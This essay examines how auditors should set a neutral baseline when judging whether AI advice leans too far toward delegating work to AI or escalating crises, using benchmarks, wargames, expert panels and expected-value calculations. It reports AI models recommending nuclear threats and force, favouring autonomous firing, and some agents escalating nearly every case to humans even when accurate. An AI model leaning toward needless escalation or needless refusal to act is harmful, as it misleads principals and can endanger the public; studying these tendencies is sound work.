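# Choosing a neutral baseline for judging whether AI advice delegates or escalates too much

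## What an audit of AI advice measures and why it needs a baseline

People and institutions now ask AI systems for advice that they used to seek from colleagues, consultants or staff officers. Some ask whether AI should take over work that people do. Others ask how hard to press a competitor, or whether to answer a threat with a bigger one. In an audit of AI advice, the auditor gives the system many cases, records its answers and judges whether they lean too far in one direction. That judgement is the hardest part, because it requires some idea of how far the advice should have gone.

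The adviser is the AI system whose recommendations the auditor examines, and the principal is the person or institution that asks for the advice and makes the decision. Delegation advice is advice on whether to hand a task or decision to an AI system instead of a person. Suppose the manager of an insurer's claims office asks a chatbot whether software should assess water damage instead of the forty people who do it now. The manager is the principal, the chatbot is the adviser, and the chatbot's answer is delegation advice.

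Escalation advice is advice on whether to raise the stakes of a rivalry, as in a military crisis or a technology race. It does not mean advice on passing a case to a senior person, as it would in a call centre. Suppose a foreign warship has rammed a government's patrol boat in disputed waters, and the defence ministry asks an AI system whether to protest, send a destroyer or threaten to fire. In *Back to the Brink*, a study of crises between states by the Dutch think tank HCSS, escalation occurs when a change in one state's behaviour crosses a threshold in the eyes of at least one other state. The ministry may consider sending a destroyer routine even if the foreign navy sees it as a provocation, so an auditor has to decide whose threshold to use before counting any advice as escalatory.

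### From answers to a verdict

An auditor needs a set of cases and a response scale, which defines the answers the adviser can give and how to count them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) has both. Two international relations scholars wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or conflict. In those 76, eight AI models had to choose one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The options appeared in random order, and each model answered every prompt five times.

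The recommendation rate, r, is the share of answers that recommend whatever the auditor is checking for. Jensen and colleagues counted nuclear threats and nuclear strikes together and found that r ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

r depends heavily on the cases as well as on the adviser. Averaged over the eight models, the nuclear rate was 31% when North Korea was the deciding state and 10% when it was the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Time pressure can matter even more. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) pitted models against each other in simulated nuclear crises and scored each move on a numbered ladder that ends at 1,000, all-out strategic war. The median peak for one model, GPT-5.2, was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline.

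The response scale has as much influence. The same ladder has negative rungs, which stand for concessions. In 21 matches no model ever chose one, though models did sometimes drop to a less aggressive rung. An auditor who counts only concessions as de-escalation would therefore record a rate of zero, while counting every step down would give a higher rate. Wording also affects the results. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) studied the related question of whether AI agents act or first ask the user's permission, and put the same 48 scenarios to ten models in five equivalent formats. The share of cases in which a model chose to act moved by at most 4 percentage points for the steadiest model and by 52.5 for the least steady.

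Next the auditor sets a baseline, b: the reference answer, or rate of answers, from which to measure departures. The excess is the difference between the two rates:

excess = r − b

A positive excess means that the adviser recommends delegation or escalation more often than the baseline does, and a negative excess means that it does so less often. Recommending either too rarely can also be a fault. A claims office may keep paying people for work that software does better, and a government that ignores one ramming may invite a second. Finally, the auditor reaches a verdict by comparing the excess with a tolerance, which is the largest departure from the baseline that the auditor will accept without reporting a fault.

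US government auditors make a similar comparison. Under GAO's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, a finding compares a condition (the situation that exists) with criteria (the required or desired state). The condition corresponds to r and the criteria to b. Tolerance corresponds to what accountants call materiality. IAASB's international standard, *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, treats a misstatement as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the information. GAO adds that auditors of public bodies may want a stricter threshold because those bodies answer to the public. By the same reasoning, an auditor of AI advice might tolerate a difference of 5 points in advice about water damage but hardly any in advice about firing on a ship.

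One published experiment allows the whole calculation because its design fixes b. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) describes a test in which eight models from 2024 saw ten past predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm, and the actual outcomes. Each model then had to bet $100 on one of the two predictors. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the algorithm had the better record in half of the trials. A model that always backed the better record would therefore choose the algorithm 50% of the time, so b is 50%. When the task was predicting students' performance, the models chose the algorithm 69.9% of the time, which is 19.9 percentage points above b.

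In the heart disease task, the models chose the algorithm in 52.8% of trials and the human in 34.6%, and stated no preference in the rest. If every answer counts, r is 52.8% and the excess is 2.8 points. Leaving out the answers with no preference raises r to about 60% and the excess to about 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the models therefore pass only if the auditor counts the answers with no preference.

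These figures are for older models. When Bo and colleagues repeated the test in January 2026 with newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, the models picked the better predictor far more reliably, and their remaining bias towards algorithms was borderline statistically significant.

### Why the rate alone cannot show a fault

If an AI adviser tells 70 of 100 claims offices to automate, whether that is too many depends on how many of them have software on offer that would do better than their staff. If the software would do better in 80 offices, the adviser is too cautious by 10 percentage points, but if it would do better in only 45, the adviser recommends automation too often, by 25 points. Measuring the adviser's 70% rate more precisely would not distinguish these cases.

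Escalation rates also need a baseline. The retired US admiral Charles Richard and a civilian co-author argue that in many crises a state needs escalation, or at least the threat of it, to get what it wants, and that deterrence is not credible without a willingness to escalate. Even if they are wrong about strategy, recommending force in, say, three crises out of ten is not evidence of a defect until someone specifies the right response to each crisis.

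A lean is a measured tendency toward one kind of recommendation, whether or not that tendency is wrong. Counting recommendations is enough to show that GLM leans toward nuclear options compared with ERNIE. An excess exists only relative to a baseline that someone has chosen and has to defend. Jensen and colleagues deliberately report only leans. They collected no expert answers to compare with, they describe their findings as "tendencies", and they warn that "calling a difference a bias would require a neutral reference point". Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, likewise use "prominence" for how often models recommend AI and reserve "bias" for tests that have a benchmark.

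An excess of zero does not show that the advice is good either. Suppose the software would do better in 70 of the hundred offices, and the adviser recommends it to 70, but 30 of those are the wrong ones. Then r equals b, yet 60 offices have received bad advice, because 30 were wrongly advised to automate and 30 that should automate were not advised to. Something similar happened in the betting test of Bo and colleagues, where two of the eight models showed no consistent tilt towards the algorithm. GPT-4 Turbo was good at spotting the better predictor, while a small Llama model was choosing at random. The quantity r − b measures tilt across a set of cases, so an auditor who also cares about accuracy has to compare the answers case by case.

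### Four meanings of "neutral"

Because the verdict depends so heavily on the baseline, the baseline should be neutral. In its standards for accountants, the IAASB lists neutrality among the characteristics of suitable criteria and explains that neutral criteria yield information "free from bias as appropriate in the engagement circumstances". This definition is nearly circular. Accountants can work with it because laws and recognised expert bodies supply many of their criteria, which practitioners may presume suitable unless something suggests otherwise, but a ministry with a damaged patrol boat has no such established criteria to use.

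Even in ordinary assurance work, the choice of what to measure is open more often than an outsider might expect. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, gives the example of customer satisfaction. One assessor might count complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases within three months. Both measures are sensible, but a firm could do well on one and badly on the other.

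Before choosing a baseline for AI advice, auditors have to decide what "neutral" means, because the word has at least four meanings and each implies a different kind of baseline.

"Neutral" can mean what informed people would say. In that case, a panel of qualified people answers the same cases as the AI, and their answers supply the baseline, b.

The baseline can be the level of delegation or escalation that the stakes justify. In that case, the auditor uses an expected-value benchmark, which is the advice that maximises average payoff given the stated probabilities and payoffs.

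"Neutral" can mean treating the options equally, and two baselines fit that meaning. The first is a balanced presentation, an answer that sets out each option with equal care and endorses none. The second is a matched comparison, which changes one feature of a case, such as the label "AI", and keeps the rest the same. The adviser's answer to one version then serves as the baseline for its answer to the other.

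"Neutral" can also mean typical. In that case, the auditor uses a cross-model consensus (the typical answer of a group of AI systems given the same case) as the baseline.

In the claims office, these four baselines could all differ. Experienced claims managers might advise keeping the staff, because they worry about the occasional claim that software gets badly wrong. A calculation of savings against the cost of errors might favour the software. An even-handed answer would recommend neither, and most chatbots might suggest automating the simple claims first. Each could fairly be called "neutral". An auditor who picks one and calls it simply "the baseline" has decided much of the verdict before asking the adviser anything, because any error in b carries over into r − b.

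Sometimes most of the meanings agree. In the betting test, an informed person would back the better record, the payoffs favour doing so, and treating human and algorithm equally leads to the same 50%. Only typical behaviour gives a different baseline. A model that chose the algorithm in 70% of the student trials would have looked ordinary among the eight models, and an auditor who used their average as b would have found no excess.

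Under the IAASB standard, practitioners should also consider who selected the criteria and how much scope for bias there is in applying them. It counts in an engagement's favour if the intended users helped select the criteria. For AI advice, those users would include the principals, who bear the consequences. A developer that picks the baseline for its own product is in a weaker position, even if it does the calculations honestly.

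### Why a small lean can matter

No single claims manager would notice a 5-point difference in how often an adviser recommends automation, but the difference matters across many offices. Suppose 20,000 offices consult an adviser that recommends automation 5 points more often than the consultants they used before, and a quarter of the offices follow whatever advice they get. About 250 offices would then automate that otherwise would not have (20,000 × 0.05 × 0.25). Human consultants also lean one way or the other, but there are many of them and their leanings partly cancel, while copies of one model all lean the same way.

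Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, describe a possible "monoculture of advice", in which decisions across a population become correlated because many people consulted the same or similar systems. In their account, whether this happens depends, among other things, on how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are and how closely people follow them.

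Rivalries involve far fewer principals, but each one's decision becomes part of the situation the other faces next. If both sides of a naval crisis consult advisers that lean slightly toward firmness, each firm reply gives the other side's adviser a more threatening situation to assess. This could still happen under formal limits on AI in command. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Jensen and colleagues point out that AI models may still shape the assessments and options those humans receive.

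The argument is weakest on the share of principals who follow the advice. Individuals can defer heavily to a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies patterns of disempowerment in everyday chatbot use, describes a professional who asks whether to send a client a status message, then on which morning, then at what hour, and wants confirmation because "my gut keeps telling me otherwise". However, in a controlled experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or with no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ across the three conditions.

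That result should lower confidence that a lean in advice leads to a lean in outcomes, but probably not to zero. Many people have settled feelings about giving to charity, whereas a claims manager who asks about automation may well be asking because the answer is unclear. There is little direct evidence on consequential decisions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that most studies so far measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and few observe whether people acted on what the system told them.

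## Expert panels: what qualified people would advise

An AI adviser takes the place of human advisers, however closely principals follow its advice. A natural baseline is therefore what a panel of qualified people would advise in the same cases.

Much of what qualified people know isn't in any manual. A loss adjuster can tell from a stain that a leak is old, and a naval attaché may know that a particular foreign captain has rammed boats before without orders. A panel may bring in this kind of knowledge, which an auditor working out the right answer from a written description will miss.

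Panel answers also show how advice changes when a chatbot replaces a consultant. If consultants would have told 50 of 100 claims offices to automate and the chatbot tells 70, that difference is useful to know even if nobody knows the ideal number. The spread of answers within a panel shows where reasonable people differ. If nine former officers split five to four over sending a destroyer, the auditor should hesitate to call either answer a fault.

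Panels are most useful where nobody can check the answer. Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that foreign policy is such a field, because states hide what they want and nobody can observe what would have happened if a government had acted differently. They call defining success in foreign policy "partly a political act". A panel does not remove the politics, but it lets the auditor say whose judgement the baseline represents.

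### Turning opinions into a baseline

In the mid-1980s, researchers at RAND, a US research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles wanted to measure how many patients had unnecessary operations and how many went without operations they needed. Randomised trials often did not exist or did not cover the kind of patient being treated, so the researchers combined the available evidence with expert judgement. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) sets out the steps of their method.

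The organisers begin by summarising the research and writing a list of cases, each specific enough that one answer fits every patient it describes. A heart surgery case might state how severe the chest pain is despite medication, which arteries are diseased, how well the heart pumps and how risky an operation would be. A water damage case could state the size of the claim, the quality of the photographs, whether the policyholder disputes the cause, and the software's error rate on similar claims.

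The organisers then recruit 7 to 15 people, traditionally nine. Professional societies nominate candidates, and the organisers look for recognised experts from different regions and kinds of practice who have no conflicts of interest.

In the first round the members work alone, usually without knowing who else is on the panel. They rate each case from 1, where the expected harms of operating greatly outweigh the benefits, to 9, where the benefits greatly outweigh the harms. They are told to use their own judgement instead of guessing what other experts would say, to imagine an average doctor in an average hospital, and to ignore cost. Someone auditing delegation advice would have to change that last instruction, since people often automate to save money.

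The members then meet for a day or two. Each receives a sheet with their own ratings and the spread of everyone else's. A moderator focuses the discussion on the cases they rated differently, to find out whether they really disagree or just pictured different patients. The members can rewrite ambiguous cases. Each member then rates every case again individually, and the moderator does not push for consensus.

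The operation is appropriate if the median of these final ratings is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. But if at least three of the nine members rate a case between 1 and 3 and at least three rate it between 7 and 9, the case counts as uncertain whatever the median. Suppose nine people rate handing a certain type of claim to software at 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7, which would normally mean "appropriate", but the three low ratings make the case uncertain.

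Some panels add a round on necessity. An operation is appropriate if it is worth doing, and necessary only if failing to offer it would be improper care. This distinction suits an audit because it leaves room for advice that is neither required nor wrong. A panel might consider 100 types of claim and find software necessary for 20, appropriate but not necessary for 25, uncertain for 25 and inappropriate for 30. An adviser could then recommend software for as few as 20 types or as many as 70 without contradicting the panel, so b is a range instead of a single number. An adviser whose rate falls within that range could still recommend software for some types where it is inappropriate and fail to recommend it for others where it is necessary.

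Medical audits have found this pattern. Fitch and colleagues cite testimony to the US Senate about a study of heart procedures in Britain, where doctors performed only a seventh as many as in the United States. Many British patients who needed a procedure went without, and many others had one they did not need.

The method also has some record of being right. In 1984 a panel rated carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear an artery in the neck, when only one randomised trial of it existed. Six more trials over the next 14 years confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 types of case and refuted none. But those types covered only about 30% of the operations performed, so most of the practice remained untested. Surgeons can also see the outcomes of many patients, while hardly anyone has comparable experience of naval crises. The record is therefore weak evidence that a panel would be right about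 escalation.

### Experts and models in the Taiwan Strait

For escalation, the closest thing to such a panel is a wargame. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds and put them into 48 teams. Each team played senior US officials advising the president in a fictional 2026 crisis, in which Chinese militia boats were crowding a US carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. The designers built the game so that no option, including doing nothing, was best.

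In the first move, the teams recommended when the ships could open fire and how far to rely on a new AI-enabled defence system. The system could either choose targets for a human to fire at or choose and fire by itself. In the second move, the teams planned a response after the system misfired and killed Chinese militia members. Teams had 21 actions to choose from across the two moves and could select several at once. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game in 80 simulations each.

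How often GPT-3.5 chose an action did not differ significantly from how often the human teams chose it for 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. By this count, GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was the most like the experts. But it was also the most likely of the three to recommend firing on Chinese vessels, by about 23 percentage points over each of the others, and the most likely to let the AI system fire by itself.

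Counting matching actions gives opening fire the same weight as increasing defence production, so a model could match experts on nearly every action and still differ on the one that starts a war. An auditor checking whether a model broadly resembles experts could reasonably pass GPT-3.5, but one concerned about the use of force would choose a few actions in advance and allow only a small difference from the experts on each.

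Results for individual actions are also mixed. All three models chose the cautious option of holding fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often let the AI system choose targets while a human fired, so these two models leaned more toward delegation than the experts but less toward shooting first. Jensen and colleagues summarise the study as finding that model responses "can be more aggressive" than those of experts, which does not mean they always are.

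The wargame also shows how uncertain a panel's own rate can be. Expert teams that de-escalated in the first move had a 65% probability of turning aggressive in the second. The probability was 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o, so with b at 65% the excess is 8, 20 and 21 points. But with only 48 teams, the 95% confidence interval for the experts runs from 50% to 78%. GPT-4's rate falls inside that range, so an auditor cannot tell whether it has any excess.

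These rates also depend on what counts as aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues call their classification subjective. They count gathering foreign intelligence as aggressive, and in the second move they count only diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalatory.

A bigger obstacle to reading these results as an audit of advice is that the researchers told each model to simulate a team of humans as accurately as it could. A difference from the experts therefore shows that the model imitated them badly. The same model might have answered differently if a ministry had asked it for its own recommendation. The imitation was also poor in other respects. The simulated players rarely disagreed with each other, and describing all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices.

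### Newer models, fewer experts

Comparable tests of current models are scarce. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 papers from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 that directly evaluate AI for foreign policy. They also note a lack of checks by practitioners. Some recent crisis studies, such as *AI Arms and Influence*, have no human comparison group.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) does have a panel, although its members were students. Six models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, replayed four crisis exercises from US graduate courses. Political science instructors had written three to six options for each decision and graded their severity. Depending on the model, the models picked the same option as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and 16% to 33% of second-round decisions. Random choice would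 match the students 17% to 33% of the time, so the second-round agreement is about what chance would produce.

The models' low agreement with the students may be only weak evidence about the models. The first round had 63 student decisions spread over 22 roles and three kinds of action, or about one student group for each decision, so we can't tell how often two student groups would have agreed with each other. If they would have agreed only 30% of the time, a model that agrees with one of them 30% of the time is as typical as any student group. The severity scores are more informative. Every model chose harsher actions in the second round than in the first, but so did the students, whose choices were moderate relative to the range of models. This gives little reason to think that current models as a group escalate more than students do.

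*Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with a panel of 77 spine surgeons on a question far from delegation or escalation. The surgeons had judged which details studies of a type of disc surgery should report, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 166 of the same items. The models put the items in roughly the surgeons' order, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.71. However, all three endorsed 31 items that fewer than half of the surgeons supported, and only one item showed a clear discrepancy in the other direction.

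An adviser with the same habit would know which claims suit software best but would still recommend software for too many of them. However, part of the habit came from the response scale. In a smaller test that required single-digit answers, the share of favourable answers fell by 30 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 2.5 points for Claude.

### Who gets a seat

The make-up of a panel can largely determine the baseline before anyone rates a case. On medical panels, doctors who perform a procedure rate it highest, followed by doctors in related specialities and then primary care doctors. A claims panel of software engineers would probably set a higher b than a panel of claims assessors whose jobs are at stake.

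Something similar is likely for escalation. In a 2022 talk at the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer presented research on 2,881 deliberations between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. He and his co-authors estimated how hawkish 1,073 decision-makers were, and argued that advisers' attitudes to force shaped what the state did. Panels of retired admirals and retired diplomats could therefore produce quite different baselines, even if every member were fully qualified.

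Mixing backgrounds and reporting each group's ratings separately both help, but recruiting more than one panel is better still. In a test that Fitch and colleagues describe, researchers randomly assigned experts to three parallel panels for each of two procedures. The panels agreed well about heart surgery but less than adequately about hysterectomy, where the evidence was weaker. The evidence on escalation is thinner than on either procedure, so parallel panels would probably differ considerably. If one panel recommends force in 20% of crises and another in 32% of the same crises, a tolerance of 5 percentage points makes no sense, because each panel would fail an audit against the other.

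### Biases that experts share

Random errors among panellists tend to cancel out, but shared biases do not. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon wrote a 2009 chapter on "hawkish biases", mental habits, such as overconfidence, that push people toward conflict. Bet On It's *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases* recounts an experiment from the chapter in which people ranked themselves against the other players before a wargame. The experiment linked overconfidence to war. The players came from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, and were not a panel of security experts, so the result may not fully apply to such a panel.

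Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) list other biases in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*. People tend to discount an offer because a rival made it, to assume that a rival intended the harm it caused, and to take big risks to avoid a loss. After the patrol boat was rammed, an official with these biases would assume that the foreign government ordered the collision, dismiss its apology and risk a show of force.

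A panel meeting may clear up misunderstandings about the cases but leave hawkishness unchanged, or even entrench it. Kertzer and colleagues ran three large group experiments to test whether discussion corrects this bias, and co-author Carly Wayne said in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that groups "may be just as likely as individuals" to move foreign policy in a hawkish direction. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) cites another experiment, in which groups started out judging an adversary more resolved than individuals did, and then revised that judgement less when new information arrived. Auditors can at least keep the blind first-round ratings and check whether the meeting moved the panel toward force.

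A hawkish panel sets the baseline b too high, which hides the same bias in the adviser. If unbiased experts would recommend force in 20% of crises and the actual panel recommends it in 30%, an adviser that also recommends it in 30% appears to have no bias. A defender of panels can reply that the ministry would have consulted these same experts if it had no AI, so the audit is correct that the AI hasn't made the advice more aggressive. That reply is fair if the auditor wants to know what the AI changes, but it doesn't settle whether 30% is too high.

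### Reluctance to hand work to software

For delegation, the bias probably makes b too low. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts and sometimes err, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more reluctant to rely on algorithms for tasks that seem subjective. A claims panel might accept software that measures a damp patch but reject software that judges whether a policyholder is telling the truth, even if both make fewer mistakes than staff. Judged against such a panel, an adviser that followed the error rates would appear to recommend automation too often.

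The Taiwan Strait wargame gives another reason to doubt expert panels. Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the AI defence system assessed threats correctly 70% to 85% of the time, and told others 95% to 99%. The difference had no significant effect on the experts' recommendations. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect, and insensitivity to accuracy is not the same as aversion. Still, if a panel's advice barely changes when the system makes far fewer errors, it would be a poor guide to when to delegate.

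Experts can also be wrong about what AI does to the people who use it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) includes a survey of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, who predicted whether conversations with a sycophantic chatbot would drive people further apart. In the experiment, the conversations brought people closer together, but 82.3% of the experts had expected a different result.

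Some reluctance to rely on software is reasonable, however. Panellists may rate it low because nobody can question it when a policyholder appeals, or because an office that dismisses its assessors cannot cope when the software fails. Error rates don't measure either problem. A moderator could ask each panellist who gave a low rating what error rate would change their mind. If they say none would, they are objecting to something other than accuracy, and the auditor should record that objection before treating the rating as a bias.

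### What an average can hide

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists independently rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none, the psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The researchers interviewed them and traced the differences to coherent but incompatible views of good care, which prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. Averaging such ratings may produce a judgment that none of the psychiatrists holds.

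Three raters are very few, and other fields may do better. But the same thing could easily happen with escalation. Suppose half the members of a panel would each recommend threatening force in 40% of crises, and the other half in 10%. The average is 25%, so an adviser that recommends it in 25% of crises has an excess of zero, although nobody on the panel would recommend it at that rate.

The RAND/UCLA rule deals with part of this problem by classing split cases as uncertain. But this may leave the most dangerous cases without a baseline, if those are the ones that divide the panel. An auditor can instead keep a separate b for each camp and report that the adviser is 15 points below one and 15 points above the other. The ministry then has to decide which camp it wants its adviser to resemble, and it is probably better placed to do so than the auditor.

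### Panels that age

Fitch and colleagues warn that ratings reflect the evidence available when the panel met, and that a new technique can make an operation suitable for patients who were once too frail for it. Ratings of software are likely to go out of date sooner. An adviser that keeps up with better products will recommend automation more often each year, so the gap between its rate and an old panel's will grow even if every recommendation is sound.

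One remedy is to write the software's performance into the cases, just as the heart panels specify how well the heart pumps. The panel would rate handing a type of claim to software that gets 2%, 5% or 10% of such claims wrong. When a new product arrives, the auditor would measure its error rate and look up the matching rating without another meeting. This works only if panellists' ratings respond to error rates, and the wargame results give some reason to doubt that they do. The list of cases also can't include abilities that nobody had thought of when the organisers wrote it, so the panel has to meet again when software takes on a new kind of work.

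Escalation ratings become outdated for other reasons. For example, if a panel rates the ramming of a patrol boat and the two navies later agree on rules for encounters at sea, the rating no longer applies, because a ramming after the agreement would be a different crisis.

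## Expected value: when handing a task to AI pays

Experts on a panel may share biases, and their ratings go out of date. An auditor can instead work out what happens to principals who follow the advice. By this standard, advice to delegate is excessive only if following it leaves the principal worse off on average than keeping the work with people. For example, the manager of a claims office pays for software, wages and mistakes, and those costs are the same whether or not nine experienced colleagues would have given the same advice.

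An expected-value benchmark is also practical because every assumption in it is a number, so a manager who disputes one can change it and see whether the advice changes. When better software comes out, the auditor only has to update the error rate. The benchmark avoids any bias panellists may have against software simply because it is software. It also measures the value lost through needless caution.

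### The delegation threshold

Suppose software wrongly assesses a share p_A of claims, and each of its errors costs c_A. If correct assessments cost nothing, its expected loss (the average loss per claim) is p_A × c_A. Staff have their own error rate, p_H, and cost per error, c_H, and the office also pays w in labour for each claim they assess. The office should delegate when the software's expected loss is lower:

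p_A × c_A < p_H × c_H + w

Suppose the software errs in 10% of claims and each error costs 1,500. Staff err in 14% of claims, with each error costing 1,000, and their labour adds 20 per claim. The expected cost per claim is 0.10 × 1,500 = 150 for the software and 0.14 × 1,000 + 20 = 160 for staff. Delegation saves an expected 10 per claim, so an adviser that recommends it is right.

A software error may cost more than a human one because it goes unnoticed for longer. The break-even cost is 160 / 0.10 = 1,600. If a software error costs more than that, the office should keep its staff even though they make more mistakes, so an auditor can't judge the choice by error rates alone.

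DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simpler rule for an AI agent that can either act on its own prediction or escalate the case to a human. In their model, escalating costs only the human's labour, so the agent should act alone if its chance of being right is above 1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost). When an error costs four times as much as the labour, the threshold is 75%.

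They told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would act alone half the time. This threshold ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models that escalated most cases even when accuracy was high. A threshold of 53% suits errors that cost about twice as much as labour, and GPT-5-nano's threshold of 91% suits errors that cost about 11 times as much, so neither can be called wrong until the costs are stated.

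The right advice also depends on how finely the principal can sort the work. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models people who cannot tell some cases apart, so they delegate a whole category if the machine's expected loss across it is lower than their own. Suppose the software errs in 5% of claims with clear photographs and 15% of the rest, and each kind makes up half the total. Its expected losses are 75 and 225 per claim, against 160 for staff on either kind. The average loss is 150 if everything is delegated, but 117.50 if only the claims with clear photographs are. Full automation is therefore the best recommendation an adviser can make with only the overall error rate, but it delegates too much if the adviser also has the information about photographs.

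Software may also pursue a goal the principal doesn't share, for example if the vendor has tuned it to hold down payouts. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) measure an agent's expected loss by the principal's values and recommend delegating when it is no higher than the principal's own. In one of their examples, Alice may open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she always opens it, she earns 2 on average. Bob knows one value that the box does not hold, but his tastes make all the payoffs seem either 4 higher or 3 lower than they are worth to her. If all combinations are equally likely, his choices earn her about 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself even though he knows more.

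Herrmann and colleagues also prove that handing an agent every possible decision makes sense only if its values match the principal's almost perfectly, while handing over one kind of decision can make sense even if their values differ considerably. An adviser can therefore be right both to recommend software for water damage claims and to oppose letting AI run the whole office. An auditor's cases need to make clear which of these the principal is asking about.

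### What a wrong rate costs

An adviser that recommends automation 25 percentage points too often may cause its principals large losses or almost none. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to tell which. It describes a person who forms a judgement, sees an AI system's recommendation and then chooses between them. The reliance level is the share of cases in which the person follows the AI, out of those where its recommendation differs from their first judgement.

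Guo and colleagues compare this person with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each source is to be right, given the information in the case. The rational baseline is the ideal decision-maker's average payoff from always following the source that is better overall. The rational benchmark is the average payoff from picking the better source in each case. The appropriate reliance level, which corresponds to b, is how often the ideal decision-maker follows the AI when picking this way.

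A real person can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI at the wrong rate, or by following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues calculate what the ideal decision-maker would earn if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. Call that payoff M, the benchmark R, the baseline R₀ and the person's actual payoff B. Then:

reliance loss = (R − M) ÷ (R − R₀)

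discrimination loss = (M − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss is the expected value lost by delegating at the wrong rate, and discrimination loss is the expected value lost by delegating the wrong cases at that rate. Dividing each loss by R − R₀ expresses it as a share of the most anyone could gain by telling the cases apart.

In an audit of delegation advice, the adviser takes the place of the person and recommends software or staff instead of choosing between two answers. It has only the information in the case description, and its recommendation rate, r, replaces the reliance level. A manager deciding whether to automate does not yet have two assessments to compare, so the auditor cannot count only disagreements. The auditor can instead count offices, leaving out any where software and staff would do equally well. The payoffs are what the principals would get by following the advice, whether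 or not they follow it.

In the earlier example of 100 claims offices, software would do better in only 45, but the adviser recommends it to 70, an excess of 25 points. We assume here that all the offices handle the same number of claims. The table shows what software would save or lose per claim and how many offices in each group receive a recommendation to automate.

| Offices | Saving per claim from software | Best advice | Best advice at a 70% rate | Adviser's actual advice |
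|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 35 |
| 25 | −1 | 0 | 25 | 20 |
| 30 | −40 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total saving, one claim per office | | 1,350 | 1,325 | 430 |

Automating every office would save 125 and automating none would save nothing, so the baseline is 125. The most anyone can gain by telling offices apart is 1,225. The adviser's reliance loss is 25 ÷ 1,225, or 2%, and its discrimination loss is 895 ÷ 1,225, or 73%, so nearly all the loss comes from recommending software to the wrong offices.

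An auditor who looked only at rates might tell the developer to make the adviser more cautious. If the developer cut its recommendations by the same proportion in every group until the rate reached 45%, the excess would be zero and the adviser would pass the audit. But the principals would be worse off, because the total saving would fall from 430 to about 276.

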